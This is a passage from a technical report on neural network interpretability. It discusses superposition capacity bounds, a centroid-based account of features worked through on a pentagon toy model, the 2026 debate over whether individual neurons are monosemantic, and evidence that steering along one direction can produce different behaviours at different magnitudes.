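Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, found an exact test for how many features can occur together and still be recovered. They simplify by treating each feature as either absent or at full strength, and they require x′ to be positive for exactly the features that are present. In the pentagon, the output for feature 1 must stay off when features 2 and 5 are present, which give it 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618. It must also switch on when features 1 and 3 are present, which give it only 1 − 0.809 = 0.191. No threshold meets both conditions, so no choice of biases works for every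 pair, and the pentagon reliably recovers its five features only when they occur one at a time.

### How many features fit

A layer with more dimensions can store many more features, but the number that can be active together grows slowly. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at once and a linear probe must recover each one to within an error ε. They proved that some multiple of k² log m dimensions is enough, and that roughly that many are necessary, apart from a factor of log k.

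The upper bound comes from limiting how much active features disturb a probe's reading. If k features are active, each may contribute an error of at most ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically have dot products of about 1/√d, so d has to grow as k²/ε². Requiring every pair of directions to overlap this little adds the factor log m. Because the bound grows only logarithmically with m, a layer can store exponentially many features as long as few are active together.

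The square arises because the probes must be linear. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the smallest set of strengths consistent with h needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Giving each linear probe a bias and an activation function does not help much, because the lower bound still applies.

These bounds cover every possible combination of k features, including the worst. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixed one combination and asked how many dimensions make a linear readout succeed with high probability when the directions are random. The answer grows as k log m. For 10,000 features, an error below 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, the formulas in the two papers give:

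| Features active together | Dimensions sufficient for every combination | Dimensions sufficient for one given combination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,300 | 520 |
| 10 | 17,100 | 1,030 |
| 20 | 68,500 | 2,060 |

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap between the worst case and random combinations of features. The number of active features their model can handle grows as √d in the worst case, but can grow almost in proportion to d for random combinations. One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7 between any two. Their theorem guarantees recovery for any three of these features but not for every set of four, although they show a set of six that the model recovers correctly.

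Vompa argues that the figure for a given combination is the relevant one, because a network only has to handle the inputs it receives. That seems reasonable for ordinary text, but trained features are not random directions. "Christmas" and "December" can point in similar directions because they often occur together. The overlap helps when they do, but becomes a problem when they don't, as in "Christmas in July".

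The linear limits also apply to standard sparse autoencoders, because they compute each coefficient with one linear step and then apply a ReLU or keep the largest values. Vompa points out that a transformer can in principle decode its own vectors in several nonlinear steps, so it might pack features too densely for such an autoencoder to separate.

### Centroids in the pentagon

The following example, which is original to this report, uses the second step of the pentagon model, h → ReLU(Wᵀh + b), as the sub-component, with every bias set to −0.35. The neurons' weight vectors are the directions w₁ to w₅. As in any single ReLU layer, the centroid is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on.

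| Features present | Sums inside the ReLUs, for outputs 1 to 5 | Activation h | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65, −0.04, −1.16, −1.16, −0.04 | w₁ | w₁ |
| 1 and 2 | 0.96, 0.96, −0.85, −1.97, −0.85 | w₁ + w₂ | w₁ + w₂ |
| 1 and 3 | −0.16, 0.27, −0.16, −0.85, −0.85 | 0.618w₂ | w₂ |

When only feature 1 is active, the centroid is exactly its direction, w₁. The filter removes the small positive interference with features 2 and 5, so the sum excludes their directions. But w₁ has a dot product of 0.309 with w₂, so a linear probe for feature 2 picks up the same interference from the centroid as from the activation.

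When two neighbouring features are active, the centroid is the sum of their directions, as is the activation. When features 1 and 3 are active, both point in the direction of feature 2, which is absent. If features are always at full strength, the activation's length shows the mistake, because it is 0.618 instead of the 1 that feature 2 alone would give. The centroid is w₂ in both cases, so it doesn't preserve the difference in length, which is the only way to tell them apart.

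Counting the directions of the centroids can also overestimate the number of features. The five neurons' boundaries divide the plane into 16 regions. One region has a centroid of zero, and the other centroids point in ten directions. Five of these are the features' directions, and the other five lie halfway between neighbouring features. A researcher who did not already know the model would need further evidence to tell that the halfway directions are combinations of features.

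The interference returns if the sub-component starts earlier, at x. For the whole map from x to x′, the chain rule multiplies each centroid by Wᵀ. When only feature 1 is present, its centroid becomes (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309), the same numbers as before the filter. The Jacobian includes the effect that a small increase in any other feature would have on output 1, even if that feature is absent.

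The model is also a favourable case because it represents and reads each feature with the same vector. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's representation and reading vectors can differ. For example, a layer could represent "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), then read "cat" with (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1). Each reading vector gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other, although the two representation vectors are 45° apart. If ReLU neurons read the features this way, the centroid for an input containing only "cat" is (1, −1), which is the reading vector for "cat" rather than its representation vector.

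This matters for steering because adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the "cat" reading by 1 without changing "happy", while adding the centroid's direction, (1, −1), raises "cat" by 2 but also lowers "happy" by 1. Garg and colleagues proved that a feature's two vectors can be almost perpendicular unless something limits their lengths. A direction found among centroids could therefore be good for detecting a feature but poor for changing it.

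### What the hypothesis leaves open

Elhage and colleagues separate the claim that features are directions from the claim that there are more features than dimensions. The linear centroids hypothesis changes only where researchers look for the directions. It leaves open how many there are and whether they are orthogonal, so a network could satisfy the hypothesis with or without superposition. Walker and colleagues do not discuss superposition in the main text.

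A sub-component's centroids have the same number of dimensions as the activations that enter it. If a network uses more features than there are dimensions and represents each feature as a direction among those centroids, the directions cannot all be orthogonal.

The centroid account could still reduce the need for superposition if later layers do not use many of the directions that researchers find among activations. Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions has 3,000 readable properties, of which later layers use 800. Those 800 could then be orthogonal in centroid space. Nobody has shown that a real model uses few enough properties for this, and the pentagon example does not, because its output depends on all five features.

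Training a sparse autoencoder on centroids assumes that there are many directions and that few are active at once. In a single ReLU layer, the centroid is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors. The layer's weight vectors therefore already form a dictionary that reconstructs every centroid exactly, with a coefficient of 1 for each active neuron and 0 for the rest. An MLP block usually has more neurons than inputs (5,120 and 1,280 in GPT2-Large), so this dictionary is overcomplete before any training. The coefficients may not be sparse, since many neurons can be active at once.

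A trained autoencoder could produce a sparser description by merging neurons that turn on and off together. If three neurons are always on for the same inputs, the single direction w₁ + w₂ + w₃ can replace all three. That direction might represent a feature, or the neurons might only be copies of one another. Researchers could compare a centroid dictionary with the neurons' weight vectors to see how much training the autoencoder adds.

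### The dispute over neurons

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the idea that superposition explains why single neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known examples had been misinterpreted. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find one of them, a car detector in the image model InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Superposition would require later neurons to recover the car signal from those neurons, and Cammarata reports that none do.

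Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of them were. In smaller versions of the model, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not mix unrelated things.

Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In many apparent mixtures, one job seemed to grow out of another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation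 must be for researchers to ignore it.

Other teams have reached related conclusions by different methods. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant computational role, but some had several unrelated ones.

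Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

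These findings concern neurons, and a network could still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects well-trained models that are close to their full capacity to use superposition, but not in their MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is needed much more in the residual stream than in the MLP neurons, that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. When a model's weights were split into subcomponents, the MLP blocks also had fewer active subcomponents than neurons, whereas superposition among neurons would suggest more.

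The evidence for clean neurons is also limited. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that the 92.2% figure comes from one model and repeats the measurement on 23 others. With the same allowance of 2.9% extra loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons per token and the largest 21.5%. The share fell with size, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. This weakens the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time, but it does not show that individual neurons have unrelated functions.

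The usual account also explains interference weights, which connect features by accident because the features overlap in the residual stream. A network can have these weights even if each of its neurons serves a single purpose. In the pentagon model, features 1 and 2 have a connection of 0.309 only because their directions overlap. The connection is not useful and the bias usually filters it out, but a researcher who traced the model's circuit from its weights would still find it.

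None of these studies computed centroids, so their implications for the hypothesis are inferences. If most neurons each represent a single feature, a centroid is a worse starting point than the neurons. A block in GPT2-Large has 5,120 neuron activations, but its centroid combines the neurons' input weights into 1,280 numbers, so the centroids would contain superposition even if the neurons did not.

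A ReLU layer's centroid depends linearly on which neurons are on, so the capacity bounds give an idea of how hard it would be to separate the neurons again. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the blocks that each token passed through. If a ReLU layer had that many neurons on, and their weight vectors were random, then by Vompa's formula about 31,000 dimensions would be enough to read every neuron's state from the centroid with 95% probability. That is far more than the few thousand dimensions of a typical residual stream, although fewer than 31,000 might also be enough.

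Centroids also give weak activations more influence than these results suggest they should have. A ReLU neuron adds its whole weight vector to the layer's centroid as soon as it switches on, whether its activation is 0.01 or 10. Gated neurons, like those Tigges and colleagues studied, have a milder version of the problem. When the gate is well open, their activation is roughly the product of two numbers, so doubling both quadruples the activation but only doubles the neuron's contribution to the centroid.

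*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) analyzes the fixed vector that each neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream. These vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The centroid of an MLP block uses only the sum of each vector's entries, so it would also lose the information that the "John" neuron promotes "John" rather than another word.

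If Linsefors is right, the centroids of MLP blocks are as crowded as activations, because they have one entry for each dimension of the residual stream. If the older account is right and neurons mix unrelated features, each weight vector in the sum is a mixture, and researchers would need a sparse autoencoder or something similar to interpret the centroids. On any of these views, separating the features takes about as much work in centroids as in activations.

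### When a direction is not enough

The activation account and the centroid account both identify features with directions, and some of the evidence against the activation account also applies to the centroid account. The mildest challenge comes from features that need several dimensions. For example, Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and found a circle of weekdays and a circle of months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use such circles in tasks like working out which day comes two days after Monday.

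A July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the outlet for Anthropic's interpretability research, describes such cases as fairly harmless. It distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, and treats linearity as more fundamental. Most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions. The centroid hypothesis could do the same by allowing planes as well as single directions, since a layer of evenly spread neurons maps a circle of activations to a circle of centroids.

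However, centroids can make a circular feature harder to recognise. Five directions in a pentagon might be five features in superposition or five values of one circular feature. Separate features can vary in strength, so their activations spread along five rays from the centre, while the values of a circular feature stay at about the same distance from it. In the pentagon model, a lone feature has the same centroid at any strength between 0.35 and 1, so each ray collapses to a single point, apart from the zero centroids of weak features, and the five points lie on a circle. With centroids, researchers would instead have to check whether two of the features ever occur together.

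In 2022, before the centroid hypothesis, Black, Sharkey and colleagues raised a more basic objection to directions. They proposed the "polytope lens", which describes a network in terms of its linear regions (polytopes). They argued that directions cannot describe how a network uses its nonlinearities, and that a region of activation space can have a single meaning even when a direction passing through it has several. They also reported that region boundaries are denser where the meaning of the activations changes.

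The pentagon model shows why length can matter as well as direction. Along w₁, the network applies different affine maps at lengths of 0.2, 1 and 1.2. No neuron is on at 0.2, only neuron 1 is on at 1, and neurons 1, 2 and 5 are on at 1.2, because 1.2 × 0.309 exceeds 0.35.

The centroid hypothesis is a compromise between the polytope lens and the activation account. It starts from the polytope lens's regions and compares them through their centroids, but it defines a feature as a direction, as the activation account does. This definition is open to the same objection if a network treats different positions along one line of centroids as different features.

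Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, provides evidence that language models can respond to activations in this way. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single steering vector that, when added to a model's activations, produces a different behaviour at each of four magnitudes, and only that behaviour. One of the four is writing with negative sentiment. This contradicts the idea that a longer vector along a feature's direction means more of the same feature.

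In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. Similarly, in the pentagon model, w₁ produces output 1, w₃ produces output 3, and their sum produces only output 2. The activations in that model are sums of feature directions by construction, so Hewitt's result can occur even in a linear representation if interference is strong enough. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two ordinary features would rarely overlap that much, but Hewitt optimised the vectors to produce the effect.

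One could object that vectors optimised in this way are unnatural and do not correspond to features the model uses. Hewitt replies that directions from sparse autoencoders or from differences of averages are no more natural, and that optimised vectors steer better. The experiments show that such vectors exist, but not that models store their own concepts this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but concludes that researchers should test this for each intervention rather than assume it.

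A small network, also original to this report, shows what a case like Hewitt's could look like among centroids. Let v be a vector of length 1 and t = v·h the position of an activation along it. The hidden layer has five neurons, ReLU(t), ReLU(t − 1), ReLU(t − 2), ReLU(t − 3) and ReLU(t − 4), and the network has two outputs:

y₁ = ReLU(t) − 2ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2)

y₂ = ReLU(t − 2) − 2ReLU(t − 3) + ReLU(t − 4)

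Output y₁ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as t goes from 0 to 2, and y₂ does the same as t goes from 2 to 4. A short steering vector along v therefore triggers the first behaviour, and a longer one triggers the second.

| Position t | y₁ | y₂ | Centroid of the hidden layer | Centroid of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | v | v |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2v | −v |
| 2.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 3v | v |
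| 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4v | −v |

The whole network's centroid is the same at 0.8 and 2.8, although the behaviours are different. The hidden layer's centroids distinguish the behaviours, but only by their distance along v. This example has one feature if features are defined as directions, but could have two if the definition also uses positions along the line. Walker and colleagues do not specify which definition they intend.

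Researchers could test this by adding Hewitt's steering vector at each of the four magnitudes and computing the centroids of a later block. If the centroids moved in a different direction at each magnitude, they would separate behaviours that share one direction among the activations, which would be an advantage for the centroid account. If they moved along a single line, both accounts would need position as well as direction to describe what the model does.
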